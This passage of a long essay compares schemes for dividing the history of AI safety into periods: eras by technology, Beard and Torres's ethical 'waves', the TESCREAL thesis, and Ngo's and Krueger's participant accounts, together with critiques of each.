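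That reader's second criticism, which matters more for dividing up the history, is that the scheme combines a distinction between kinds of AI with one between kinds of safety problem, and the two need not change together. Case's own examples support this, because a problem from each era turns up on the other side of 2000, where she divides them. She treats the tendency of almost any goal to lead an AI to grab resources as a problem of the logic era, but Omohundro's paper on it dates from 2008. One of her examples of learned prejudice, a problem of the later era, is a program from the 1980s that a London medical school used to screen applicants. Its developers had tuned it to agree with human screeners, and it took points off people with non-European names.

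The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, mixes technology with other markers. Its page *History of AI Safety* lists five "eras":

| Era | Dates given | What the name refers to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early Warnings | 1950s to 2000 | A kind of writing |
| The MIRI Era | 2000 to 2015 | An organization |
| Deep Learning Revolution | 2012 to 2020 | A technology |
| Mainstream Era | 2020 to present | The field's standing |
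| Key Publications | none | A reading list |

These dates put 2013 in both the MIRI era and the deep-learning revolution. The overlap can be accurate, since an organization can stay central to safety research for several years after a new technology has begun to transform AI, and a single boundary would hide that. But when two eras overlap, the start of one no longer marks the end of the other, so each ending needs its own explanation. It's unclear from the names why the MIRI era ends in 2015, or why the deep-learning revolution should end when the field becomes mainstream. The first four entries are better read as separate histories of different things. "Key Publications" has no dates and isn't a period.

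### How theory comes to look like preparation

Defining the modern era by its experiments makes it easy to read earlier theoretical work as a first draft. Burden et al. say that the early speculations set the stage for the more academic discussion that followed. In its short account of the field's origins, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) goes further and traces the main kinds of safety research to the agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which it says "operationalized" Bostrom and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns in 2016 as five technical problems.

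That sequence oversimplifies the history. One of the five problems, robustness to distributional shift (reliable behaviour on data unlike the training data), looks more like an existing concern of machine learning than a technical version of the paperclip machine. A year before "Concrete Problems", Soares and colleagues had also used an off switch to turn a philosophical worry into a precise technical problem, without running an experiment. The word "operationalized" covers both making an idea precise and making it testable, which are separate steps.

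Choosing a later technology as the boundary groups even more of the past together. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, has a section on views "before LLMs" (large language models). It names Wiener and Yudkowsky together as pioneers whose discussions remained largely theoretical and received little attention from researchers. Wiener was writing in 1960 and Yudkowsky about forty years later, with formal tools that Burden and his co-authors place in a different era. A division based on language models does not distinguish that second era from the one before it.

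Some people would argue that theory deserves its low status. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) favors making AI safer step by step over trying to devise a mechanism that would make strong AI completely safe. It argues that complex systems that work have almost always evolved from simpler ones, so a large design worked out from scratch is unlikely to succeed. It also warns that abstract work does nothing for the safety culture of the empirical researchers who will build the systems. It still gives philosophy a role in clarifying goals and finding possible future failures, which roughly amounts to preparing for other people's work.

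But *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* also concedes that a paradigm shift in machine learning would reduce the intellectual value of earlier empirical safety work, though not its benefits for safety culture. Experiments on an abandoned technology would look preliminary too. Whether theory or experiment counts as the preliminary stage therefore depends partly on which technology AI ends up using.

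The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) classifies research by method without putting the methods in chronological order. It lists theoretical frameworks and purely philosophical research as categories alongside empirical ones. A philosophical paper from 2024 fits this classification, but a division into eras would make it look like a holdover from an earlier era.

### Agent foundations after 2016

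Agent foundations, mathematical work on idealized agents, is the hardest case for all these schemes. Textbook decision theory treats the agent as standing outside the world it acts on, but a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it reasons about. MIRI researchers wanted a rigorous account of agents in that position, and this part of agent foundations is called embedded agency. "Logical Induction", a prominent 2016 result by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant set out the open questions of embedded agency in 2018.

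Researchers continued this work partly because of deep learning. Burden et al. explain that MIRI thought it would be very hard to align systems that even their builders understood so poorly, and that progress required a deeper account of what intelligence is. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) supports this concern by pointing out that developers judge a deep-learning system safe largely by searching for dangerous behaviour and failing to find it, which is weaker than a guarantee. Stronger concepts might let people design AI in a more principled way. According to Burden et al., the main difficulty is that the mathematics may not be ready in time if deep learning scales to superintelligence fairly straightforwardly.

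Agent foundations therefore belongs to their second era by method, though much of it dates from the third. In Case's scheme, it addresses problems from the logic era but was done well into the intuition era. The Longterm Wiki ends the MIRI era before MIRI published its best-known work on the subject.

Agent foundations research fits this division only if a boundary marks the start of something without marking the end of what came before. That research is consistent with the claim that experiments became an important part of the field some years after 2012, but not with the claim that the field moved from theory to experiment, because some people stayed with theory. Burden et al. mostly make the first claim and say that not every line of research turned to experiments, but readers could easily infer the second from the names and order of their eras.

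*Whose Safety?* (2026) counts agent foundations as 17.6% of the safety papers in its sample for 2020 and 0.6% for 2025. These figures are good evidence that experimental and applied papers came to greatly outnumber agent foundations papers at the venues sampled, but much weaker evidence that agent foundations itself declined. Its share could have fallen this far without any drop in the number of papers. Some years in the sample have fewer than 50 safety papers, and the 2020 percentages would fit a total of 34, with six on agent foundations; six papers would also be 0.6% of a thousand. The sample includes machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, but some agent foundations work appears elsewhere. Garrabrant's list of open questions, for example, came out on MIRI's own website.

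## Periods set by ethical outlook

Agent foundations is an awkward case for any scheme where one period ends as the next begins. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, avoid the problem by dividing the past into "waves" that can run at the same time. Their criterion is largely ethical, since the waves differ most in what researchers valued and so in what they feared losing. (Richard Ngo also divides the history of AI safety into waves, but he defines them differently.)

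This history covers existential risk studies, an academic field that studies AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and climate change. The account stops in 2020.

### A prehistory and three waves

Beard and Torres put two groups in the prehistory: writers of speculative fiction and, after the Second World War, concerned scientists. Byron imagined a lifeless Earth in his 1816 poem "Darkness", and ten years later Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, whose hero watches the rest of humanity die. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a study of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight. Most of these people worried about one particular kind of disaster.

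The field begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks", which treated all such risks as a single subject and marked the start of a transhumanist wave.

A longtermist wave followed as effective altruism grew after 2009. Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Effective altruists at first focused on global poverty, but some concluded that they could help more people by protecting the future, since most people who will ever live have not been born yet. Effective altruists compare causes by how neglected, tractable and important they are, and actions by their expected value. Sagan had calculated that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity survived on Earth for another ten million years. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 500 million lives in expectation. Some critics doubt the method because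 it produces results like this.

The most recent wave, which includes earth scientists, disaster researchers and policy scholars, is about global systems. Beard and Torres give a 2014 paper as an early example. In 2018 Shahar Avin and five colleagues at Cambridge analysed a global catastrophe as a combination of a critical system that breaks down, a way for the damage to spread worldwide, and a failure to prevent or contain it. The following year the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, to slow ones such as soil erosion and overfishing. Researchers in this wave don't share a single ethical theory, and some of them reject the idea that people should maximize future value.

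### Four tests, applied to the transhumanist wave

Beard and Torres tell waves apart by how researchers define their key terms, which values motivate them, how they classify risks, and what methods they use. The transhumanist wave is the easiest to test because much of the evidence is in Bostrom's 2002 paper.

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Earlier writers had mostly worried about extinction or the collapse of civilization. His definition also covers a future in which people survive in comfort but never achieve what they could have.

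Beard and Torres identify two of his values that determine what they could have been. One is total utilitarianism, which holds that more well-being in the universe is always better, so a larger population is better as long as its members have lives worth living. The other is transhumanism, which adds that posthuman lives could be far richer than human ones.

Bostrom's classification follows from these values. He sorted existential risks by their outcomes:

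- In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster.
- In a "crunch", human life continues but people can never become posthuman.
- In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but a very narrow one compared with what was possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses the things we value.

Posthumanity appears in three of the four definitions. Someone who doesn't want to become posthuman would have little use for the "crunch" category, which could include a peaceful and prosperous human world.

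Definitions, values and classifications support a boundary at 2002, but methods don't. Beard and Torres write that researchers in this wave largely fell back on the concerned scientists' approach of taking one cause at a time, tracing its path to disaster and looking for a place to interrupt it. The wave's other method was anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from one's own position in space and time. In the doomsday argument, for example, each person reasons as if they were a random sample of everyone who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. If the final total is 200 billion, someone alive today is near the middle, but if it is 100 trillion, they are improbably early. The smaller total is therefore more likely than it seemed, and so is an early end to humanity. But the philosopher John Leslie had already defended this argument at length in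 1996, six years before the wave supposedly began.

The line between the transhumanist and longtermist waves is less clear. In the chapter, Bayesian reasoning is a method of the longtermist wave. But Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, the closing essay of another collection, lists it among the shared assumptions of the first decade of the century, where Burden et al. also place it. Beard says researchers in the following decade had "a far weaker set of assumptions", which sounds more like the old outlook loosening than a new one arriving.

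### What is left of a boundary

Beard and Torres say that the waves are not cohesive social groups or schools of thought, and that later waves did not replace earlier ones. They add that many scholars have moved between waves and would not necessarily report any strong change of mindset.

The boundary is best understood as marking the arrival of an alternative, since no group broke up, nobody had to change sides and no research stopped. On this account, a researcher in 2005 who cared about human extinction but rejected utilitarianism had few categories or methods in the field designed for that outlook, but by 2020 there was a body of work to build on. The boundary could still be wrong if the alternative turns out to have been available earlier, as Leslie's version of the doomsday argument was. A historian also can't use the boundary to infer what a particular researcher believed from the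 year they wrote.

### Where AI safety falls

SIAI and Yudkowsky appear in the transhumanist wave, as part of an optimistic branch that wanted to help bring about the singularity. Beard and Torres date the institute's founding to 2005, but it was founded in 2000. Bostrom's 2002 warning that a superintelligence with the wrong goal might destroy humanity belongs to the same wave. In the longtermist wave, effective altruists gave money to MIRI and to Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and many of them prioritized the "control problem" of how to build a superintelligence whose values match human ones. In the systems wave, researchers added "medium-term" dangers such as the malicious use of AI.

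Bostrom appears in all three waves. Beard and Torres discuss his 2019 classification of civilization's vulnerabilities alongside the work of the systems wave, although they think it keeps the older focus on hazards. His book *Superintelligence* starts a period in the familiar sequence, but it doesn't start a wave.

The scheme loses much of its content when it is applied to AI safety alone. The transhumanist and longtermist waves shared the same main fear, and some of the same people worked on it in both. The waves differed in how much money was available and why people chose the problem. Beard and Torres explain that effective altruists chose AI because it looked tractable and neglected compared with, for example, nuclear security and climate change, not necessarily because they thought it was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. A history therefore has to include those competing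 causes to explain the choice.

The systems wave almost vanishes too, because most of the papers that define it are about ecosystems, infrastructure and disaster policy. The scheme also leaves out deep learning, which changed the daily work of many safety researchers.

The scheme helps explain the "separation from transhumanism" that *Timeline of AI safety* dates to 2013, because effective altruists could fund much the same research without wanting people to become posthuman.

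### How values decide what counts as a catastrophe

The case for dividing the history by values is that people's values determine which outcomes they consider catastrophes. Bostrom called wars, epidemics and famines "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because none of them had settled humanity's long-term fate. Someone concerned mainly with people alive today would call many of the same events catastrophes and want to study them.

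*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but without major technological progress. Bostrom's definition counts both this future and extinction in a nuclear war as existential catastrophes. A researcher who accepts the definition will study technological stagnation as a threat, whereas one who rejects it might study how to bring that future about. If most researchers in a field changed their minds about the definition, the field's research would change too.

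Cremer and Kemp see the same effect in AI policy. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord names AI as the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years, but he recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping AI development. Cremer and Kemp suspect that this is partly because advanced AI is central to the future that he and others hope for. Their suspicion is hard to test, and Yudkowsky is a strong counterexample. He helped found the singularitarian movement, but he now wants an indefinite pause in AI research because his beliefs about the danger have outweighed his hopes for the technology.

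The argument from values is also weaker for AI safety than for the wider field, because extinction is the outcome people disagree about least. Beard and Torres observe that every mainstream ethical theory seems to condemn causing it. Anyone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a reason to work on the problem, whatever they think of posthumans. Values matter more when the probability of extinction is very small, or when the feared outcome is something else.

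### The authors' own wave

A sceptic might notice that the newest wave is the one closest to Beard and Torres, who named it. When their chapter appeared in September 2024, its contributors' notes listed Beard as a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Work in this wave includes the centre's 2018 classification, by Avin and colleagues, and Torres's own research on "agential risk", the danger from anyone who might destroy the world if they had the means.

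Beard and Torres openly place themselves "squarely within" the most recent paradigm, the systems wave, and add that longtermist research also offers valuable insights. But their treatment of the paradigms isn't quite even. They end their accounts of the novelists, the concerned scientists, the transhumanists and the longtermists with the limitations of each approach. They acknowledge that the systems wave has looser definitions and one underdeveloped framework, but end that account with lessons for the rest of the field.

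They also make the wave sound bigger than their own evidence suggests. In their conclusion, they call it one of the field's two dominant paradigms, but they estimate that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", are effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

In May 2021, Cremer and Kemp found that one of the systems wave's main papers, a 2018 framework drawing on disaster studies, had 24 citations, while Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk, from 2002 and 2013, had 1,046 between them. Adjusted for age, that is roughly 39 citations a year for each of Bostrom's papers and 8 for the newer one. Cremer and Kemp had no obvious reason to understate the wave's influence, since Kemp worked at the same Cambridge centre as Beard and their paper shares many of the wave's concerns.

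The best reply is that an approach can be new and distinct before it is popular. Anyone can check the papers' dates, and the papers classify risks differently from Bostrom's. This is enough for a boundary that marks the arrival of an alternative, but "wave" is a misleading name for it because the word suggests that a large part of the field adopted the approach.

### One approach throughout

Cremer and Kemp emphasize continuity. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that founded the field and remains by far the most influential. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which holds that, in at least some situations, people may be obliged to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future. In 2021 they saw "no coherent alternative". The 2024 reprint of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) still describes the field as "currently dominated"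 by this approach. The reprint is the second chapter of an anthology whose first chapter divides the field's history into three waves.

The two accounts disagree about how much a later definition of existential catastrophe differs from Bostrom's. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...". Beard and Torres say that this differs markedly from Bostrom's definition, and they use it to distinguish the longtermist wave. Cremer and Kemp call the two definitions very similar.

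Both descriptions are partly right. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted their definition to cover cases such as a world dictatorship that eventually collapses, which Bostrom's wording misses because the damage isn't permanent. They also left "value" open, so someone who doesn't want a posthuman future can use the definition. But Ord, one of its best-known users, kept many of the older values. Cremer and Kemp point out that his description of humanity's potential at the end of *The Precipice* gives a great deal of attention to transhumanist expansion into space.

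The two pairs of authors also disagree because they look for change in different ways. Cremer and Kemp treat the techno-utopian approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that real examples fit only roughly, much as people call very different economies capitalist. A text can drop transhumanism and still count as techno-utopian, so they tend to find continuity. Beard and Torres use four separate tests, which give them more chances to find a break. Cremer and Kemp also want to reform the field more than to write its history. They argue that it relies on a combination of views that few people hold, and a single dominant approach is easier to criticize on those grounds.

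### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres published a paper in the journal *First Monday* about the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, their central claim is that much of the motivation for building AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they also argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety because it is not designed for a specific application. On this view, research on "safe AGI" is part of the project they criticize.

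TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want posthuman minds to spread through space. The rationalists are a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) more neutrally describes these groups as "distinct but overlapping communities" whose ideas gave rise to the alignment perspective.

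The TESCREAL thesis conflicts with any division of the history in which AI safety leaves its transhumanist past behind, because it treats longtermism and safety research as later members of the same family as the singularitarians. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, had already applied the idea to current disputes, tracing both the people who want to build AGI quickly and those who expect it to kill everyone back to the TESCREAL bundle. SIAI's original mission, which was to build an AI, fits this account well.

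Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* largely defends the groups that Torres criticizes, but grants that they share some assumptions. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying AI will cause deaths, while Yudkowsky wants to stop it, yet both expect AI to shape the future and think humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

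Brennan complains that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who believe AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

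The objection about beliefs is sound, but it doesn't refute the claim about ancestry. Globaia, in a digest of the *First Monday* paper, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all of the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to them. The lineage may still be accurate, but a historian can't use it to infer what a particular safety researcher believes.

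The quarrel is about values as well as facts, as one of Brennan's own examples shows. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that, given this figure, a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes, while other people should perhaps just give climate change a bit more priority than they do now. The two groups agree about the probability, so the difference in what they should do comes from their values.

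### Two histories with one co-author

Torres is an author of both the history with three waves and the account of a single lineage. Both were published in 2024, although a version of the waves chapter dates from 2020. The two are more compatible than they look, partly because the first is about how scholars have studied existential risk and the second is about why people are trying to build AGI.

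Beard and Torres also describe continuity between the waves in their chapter. They write that the longtermist wave built on transhumanist foundations, and that the vast majority of the earlier researchers embraced effective altruism. In their conclusion, they describe only two current paradigms: longtermism, which they trace back to the earlier futurist outlook, and the study of global systems. The transhumanist and longtermist waves could then be two phases of the TESCREAL lineage, with the systems wave as the break from it. This would leave AI safety with only one major ethical boundary, at the systems wave, where the field is least involved because most of that wave's work is about other risks.

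The accounts conflict if TESCREAL means a single ideology that all its members share. According to Beard and Torres, effective altruism differed from the transhumanist wave because it required no prior commitment to transhumanism. Brennan's objection is very similar, and Torres had already made the point with Beard.

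## Periods set by participants' strategy and reception

Like Torres, Richard Ngo, an alignment and governance researcher who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before becoming independent, has published two histories of these years. Both place a boundary around the founding of OpenAI, but in the first a period of growing influence begins there, and in the second a decline does.

### Three waves of influence

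In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, the transcript of his 2024 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, Ngo (2025) divides the history of AI safety and effective altruism into three waves. He treats the two movements together because he thinks they are intertwined, at least intellectually.

| Wave | Examples Ngo gives | Outlook he says it needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
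| Orientation, 2005 to 2013 | FHI, LessWrong and the blog Overcoming Bias; the first effective altruists in Oxford | Consequentialism |
| Mobilization | Open Philanthropy, *Superintelligence*, the founding of OpenAI, DeepMind's AGI safety team | Deontology |
| Influence on the world at large | The collapse of FTX, ChatGPT, open letters, safety summits and institutes | Virtue ethics |

He calls the dates of the first wave a little arbitrary and gives none for the other two. His examples put the start of the second around 2014 or 2015 and the start of the third in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

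The ethical theories in the right-hand column differ in how they judge actions. Consequentialists look at the results, deontologists at whether the action breaks a rule, such as the one against lying, and virtue ethicists at the character and motives of the person acting. In the first wave, people were working out which problems mattered, so it helped to ask what would do the most good and to ignore conventional assumptions. In the second, they had companies to build and money to give away. A funder could back many projects in the hope of a few enormous successes, since the worst outcome for a start-up is usually that it goes bankrupt. But people with money and influence also have chances to deceive others, so they needed firm rules against it. Ngo gives FTX as an extreme example of what happens without such rules.

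Ngo argues that by the third wave, having a big effect is no longer enough, because someone who shapes AI regulation can do great damage as easily as great good. The rest of the world also starts to react, so people can no longer plan as if their surroundings will stay the same. Politics has few bright lines, which makes rules a weaker protection than they are in business. He concludes that people need to do the right things for the right reasons, so that others will want to work with them.

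Ngo blames the environmental movement for blocking nuclear power and so causing climate change, and he warns that AI safety advocates might likewise end up speeding up AI or concentrating power over it. To avoid this, he thinks they would need what he calls sociopolitical thinking, an understanding of the large forces that will move politics over the coming decades. In his own attempt, he picks two forces: technology multiplies what talented people can do, and bureaucracy keeps growing. People alarmed by the first tend to see AI risk as anarchy and want central control, while those alarmed by the second see it as a concentration of power and want decentralization. Ngo fears that the two camps will become as hostile to each other as America's political parties.

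The waves support this conclusion because mistakes have worse consequences in each wave than in the one before. A historian could use this criterion and test it by asking whether the movement changed the behaviour of people outside it. Beard and Torres defined their waves partly by values that researchers held, whereas Ngo uses ethical labels for the outlook each wave needed and says that people sometimes lacked it. The table therefore doesn't show that safety researchers in 2016 were deontologists. FTX appears both as a failure of second-wave conduct and as an opening event of the third wave, which makes sense only if the boundary marks a change in how far the consequences reached rather than in how people behaved.

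### What readers objected to

Only one of the main objections directly concerns a boundary between periods. A LessWrong commenter, Noosphere89, replied to Ngo that the world had not yet weighed in very much on AI safety, and that planners could treat it as mostly fixed. If so, the third wave was still partly a forecast in March 2025. Ngo could point to the summits and institutes, but these show only that governments were paying attention, and his argument requires outside interests to have begun steering the subject toward their own ends.

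Another commenter, Raemon, agreed with much of the talk but argued that "be virtuous" does not tell anyone what to do, because it matters a great deal which virtues are meant. In Raemon's view, environmentalists had lacked particular virtues that a general commitment to virtue ethics would not have supplied. The objection weakens the link between the third wave and the outlook Ngo assigned to it, but does not dispute the third wave as a period.

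Most of the other criticism was about politics. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who also publicly criticized mainstream environmentalism found Ngo's description of it too extreme to take seriously. Ngo replied that he had been polemical on purpose, because people treat the movement's failures as separate accidents when they are signs of something systemic. He conceded that saying "caused" without qualification was sloppy, and that including such strong material in a talk about AI was probably "a bit of an own goal".

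Ngo also conceded a point about Elon Musk, whom he had presented as a champion of decentralization. After a commenter replied that Musk stood to gain from centralized power, Ngo admitted that he should have separated people's stated platform from what they really want. He suggested it might be more accurate to say that they favour decentralization until they are in a position to centralize power themselves, though he thought this was probably too cynical. Ngo had also attributed the gap between American and European economic growth to regulation. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, titled *Third wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, calculated that population growth explains almost all of the gap since 2000, but later said he might have rushed a supporting point about productivity.

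These exchanges weaken Ngo's map of present-day politics much more than his division of the past into periods. If anything, they support his complaint that people in AI safety have been bad at this kind of thinking.

### The same turning point as a decline

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), the second post of a retrospective on the field, places its main boundary around the time that OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in AI safety. Both events also belong to the mobilization wave, but here Ngo uses them to date a partial shift to "pragmatic alignment". He uses the term for a group of people who justified their work by its expected effect on how advanced AI would turn out, and who almost never called out others for misusing such arguments.

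"Concrete Problems" was an early step in the shift, and Paul Christiano's public writings did most to change people's minds. Christiano doubted that AI would advance in a sudden jump, and he urged researchers to prepare for "prosaic AGI", built with existing methods and without any fundamental discovery about intelligence. Ngo thinks Christiano has turned out to be right on both points. Iterated amplification and debate, which researchers were discussing around 2018, were an intermediate stage. In the last stage, researchers scaled up language models and trained them with human feedback. By then, Ngo writes, the community was accepting essentially any argument that building AI, or allying with an AI company, would help safety.

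One such argument, about "overhangs", held that speeding up AI now would use up the easy improvements, making later progress slower and less dangerous. Ngo objects that people made this argument for whichever input to AI progress they wanted to speed up, while assuming that some other input would still limit progress. If every input is sped up, none is left to slow progress later.

His two accounts differ about what came before the boundary. In the talk, consequentialist thinking belongs to the first wave. In *What just happened?*, arguments from consequences were only in the background at first, and became central when effective altruists brought their way of thinking into the field. He is more consistent about the next period, when, in both accounts, people needed more deontology than they had.

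They also give MIRI's early work very different roles. Ngo does not name MIRI among his examples of the orientation wave, though its research would count there as preparation for action. In the retrospective, MIRI's research is an alternative that most of the field abandoned. Ngo quotes Nate Soares, who in 2015 described this research as asking what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler." People asking this were trying to understand the problem, and Ngo doubts that they were guided much by the plan of advancing alignment faster than AI's capabilities. He also credits MIRI with later keeping its research private by default, for fear of speeding up AI.

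Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI's strategy, challenged this contrast in the comments on the first post. He pointed out that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. If the early period contained such large errors, the boundary does not separate clear thinking from confusion. Ngo answered that the plan failed gracefully, since its first step was to solve the theory and MIRI never got far enough to build anything dangerous. His answer is a fair defence of the plan's effects, but it doesn't show that the people who made the plan were thinking clearly.

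The talk and the retrospective also place ChatGPT differently. In the talk it helps start the third wave, while in the retrospective it is the outcome of the pragmatic period and descends partly from work that its researchers called alignment research.

The case for this boundary is weaker if one rejects Ngo's view that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. Christiano has defended his work on human feedback and doubts that it mattered much for ChatGPT. A historian who agreed with him could keep a boundary at around the same date, but it would mark a change of method, much like the one Burden et al. place after *Superintelligence*.

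### How machine-learning researchers received the concern

David Scott Krueger divides the same years by how machine-learning researchers reacted to concerns about AI safety. He is a professor at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, and a "doomer", a nickname for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. His series of posts, *Diary of a Doomer* (Krueger, 2026), describes how these researchers went from unaware of the concerns to hostile, then respectful, and then willing to work on alignment themselves.

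Krueger began a master's degree in 2013 at the University of Montreal, then a leading centre of deep learning. He expected the experts to have good reasons not to worry about extinction, to be looking forward to humanity's replacement, or not to have really thought about it. A few, alarmingly, welcomed replacement, but the rest hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would probably "eat the earth", and everybody looked at him as if he were crazy.

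In the first post, the pivotal event is the publication of *Superintelligence*. Krueger believes AI researchers would happily have kept ignoring the subject, and engaged with it only because press coverage of the book made them feel they had to defend themselves. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, attributed the concerns to people reading too much science fiction. Bengio also sent the research group a critical article about FLI's first big open letter. Krueger wrote back in partial support of the alarmists, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

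*Timeline of AI safety* counts these years as part of the field's mainstreaming. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a subject can gain respect among philosophers and philanthropists while engineers still ridicule it. The timeline covers donors, books and institutions, whereas Krueger was describing the people who built the systems.

By the end of the second post, researchers respect AI safety as a legitimate topic, though perhaps grudgingly. The next change begins in 2020. Language models such as GPT-3 could already do a good deal, but getting them to do it took specialized skill, so methods for steering them became commercially valuable. Krueger says that at first students wanted to work on alignment and their professors called it a waste of time. Within a few years almost everyone accepted alignment as a core technical problem, usually adding that it was not an existential risk.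 Separately, from 2021 and more often in 2022, established professors began to approach him privately with serious worries about human extinction.

The third and fourth stages therefore measure different things. Researchers took up alignment at this time because it was useful, and most of them were not seriously engaged with the worry that had led Krueger into the field.

### Two names that changed places

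The term that researchers accepted also changed between these stages. They first came to respect "AI safety", in what Krueger calls a sanitized version without existential risk. Later, "alignment", which they had dismissed as describing a non-problem, became commonplace in machine learning. By then it often meant getting a language model to do what its developers and users wanted.

Anthropic's first paper shows how broadly the word "alignment" could be used. In it, Anthropic set out to train an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and described this as tackling alignment directly. In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that Anthropic was creating the assistant in order to have something to align, and that making a model more helpful also makes it more capable. He now wants to give up "alignment research" as a rallying cry. He thinks "AI safety" is an even worse term, now useful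 mainly for describing a social circle.

This makes it risky to use a change in vocabulary to date a change of mind. A machine-learning researcher who started writing about alignment in 2021 may have come to share Krueger's concern or may just have wanted a better chatbot. *Timeline of AI safety* treats the arrival of these terms as too gradual to date, and changes in what the words meant are even harder to see in a list of events.

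### What only participants can report

The main reason to take these histories seriously is that much of the evidence for dating a period was never published. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei argued around 2018, in a long document he never released, that AI would improve mainly through scale. That was before the scaling laws were published in 2020, which might otherwise be used to date the belief. In 2019 Jan Leike, on similar grounds, told DeepMind's safety team to expect AGI in about six years, and Ngo recalls that almost nobody there was sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. The forecast was too early, but it shows that some insiders were planning around scale earlier than the published record suggests.

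Participants can also correct that record. In a passage about GPT-2 in *The Infinity Machine*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby names Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it.

Motives are even harder to recover from documents. Ngo discovered that he had once downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to challenge AGI companies, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. An archive might preserve the vote without any record of that fear. Ngo also says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company. Krueger describes researchers hinting at their worries to see how others would react. If he is right, a historian who relied on what they published would date their alarm too late.

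### Whose turning points they are

Memory is a weak source when nobody else can check it. For example, Ngo wrote in *What just happened?* that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back the scaling-laws paper, but retracted the claim after seeing further evidence.

The periods also tend to follow the career of the person describing them. Krueger describes researchers as unaware of the risk in the year he joined them, when by his own account he was lying low and seldom raised the subject. But his email to Bengio's group recommended a series of interviews with researchers about risks from AI, and he recognized the names of Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, among others. At least a few people in the field had evidently been asked about these risks. He also wrote that the study of them was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field", which is surprising at the start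 of a hostile period. "Unaware" and "hostile" are probably good descriptions of his laboratory and the conferences he attended, but less reliable ones of AI research in general.

The series leads up to the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Krueger says he initiated. He has since moved from research towards public advocacy. On the podcast For Humanity, he discusses his new nonprofit, Evitable, and why he thinks research alone won't be enough. A history in which colleagues slowly change their minds and then sign a public statement suits his advocacy, though the statement and the change in opinion may still be as important as he believes.

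Ngo's boundaries fit his own life less closely, since he joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, years after the turning point he identifies. But his employers do affect what he can see. He describes meetings and moods at those two companies, and judges Anthropic largely by its papers. A commenter on *What just happened?* from ACS, a small research group, wrote that at a retreat in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable and decided not to write them up. The commenter argued that hardly anybody gives credit for holding back work like this, and that people listen to Ngo partly because he worked at famous laboratories. Histories by participants will therefore tend to come from people who joined the big companies and to leave out those who stayed away.

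These accounts define their last period partly by what people ought to do next. Ngo uses the title of his talk to say what the third wave needs, and he ends his retrospective by asking the whole community to stop and think again. It is hard to say when a period defined this way has ended, because it could end when the effort succeeds, when it fails or when the author changes their mind.

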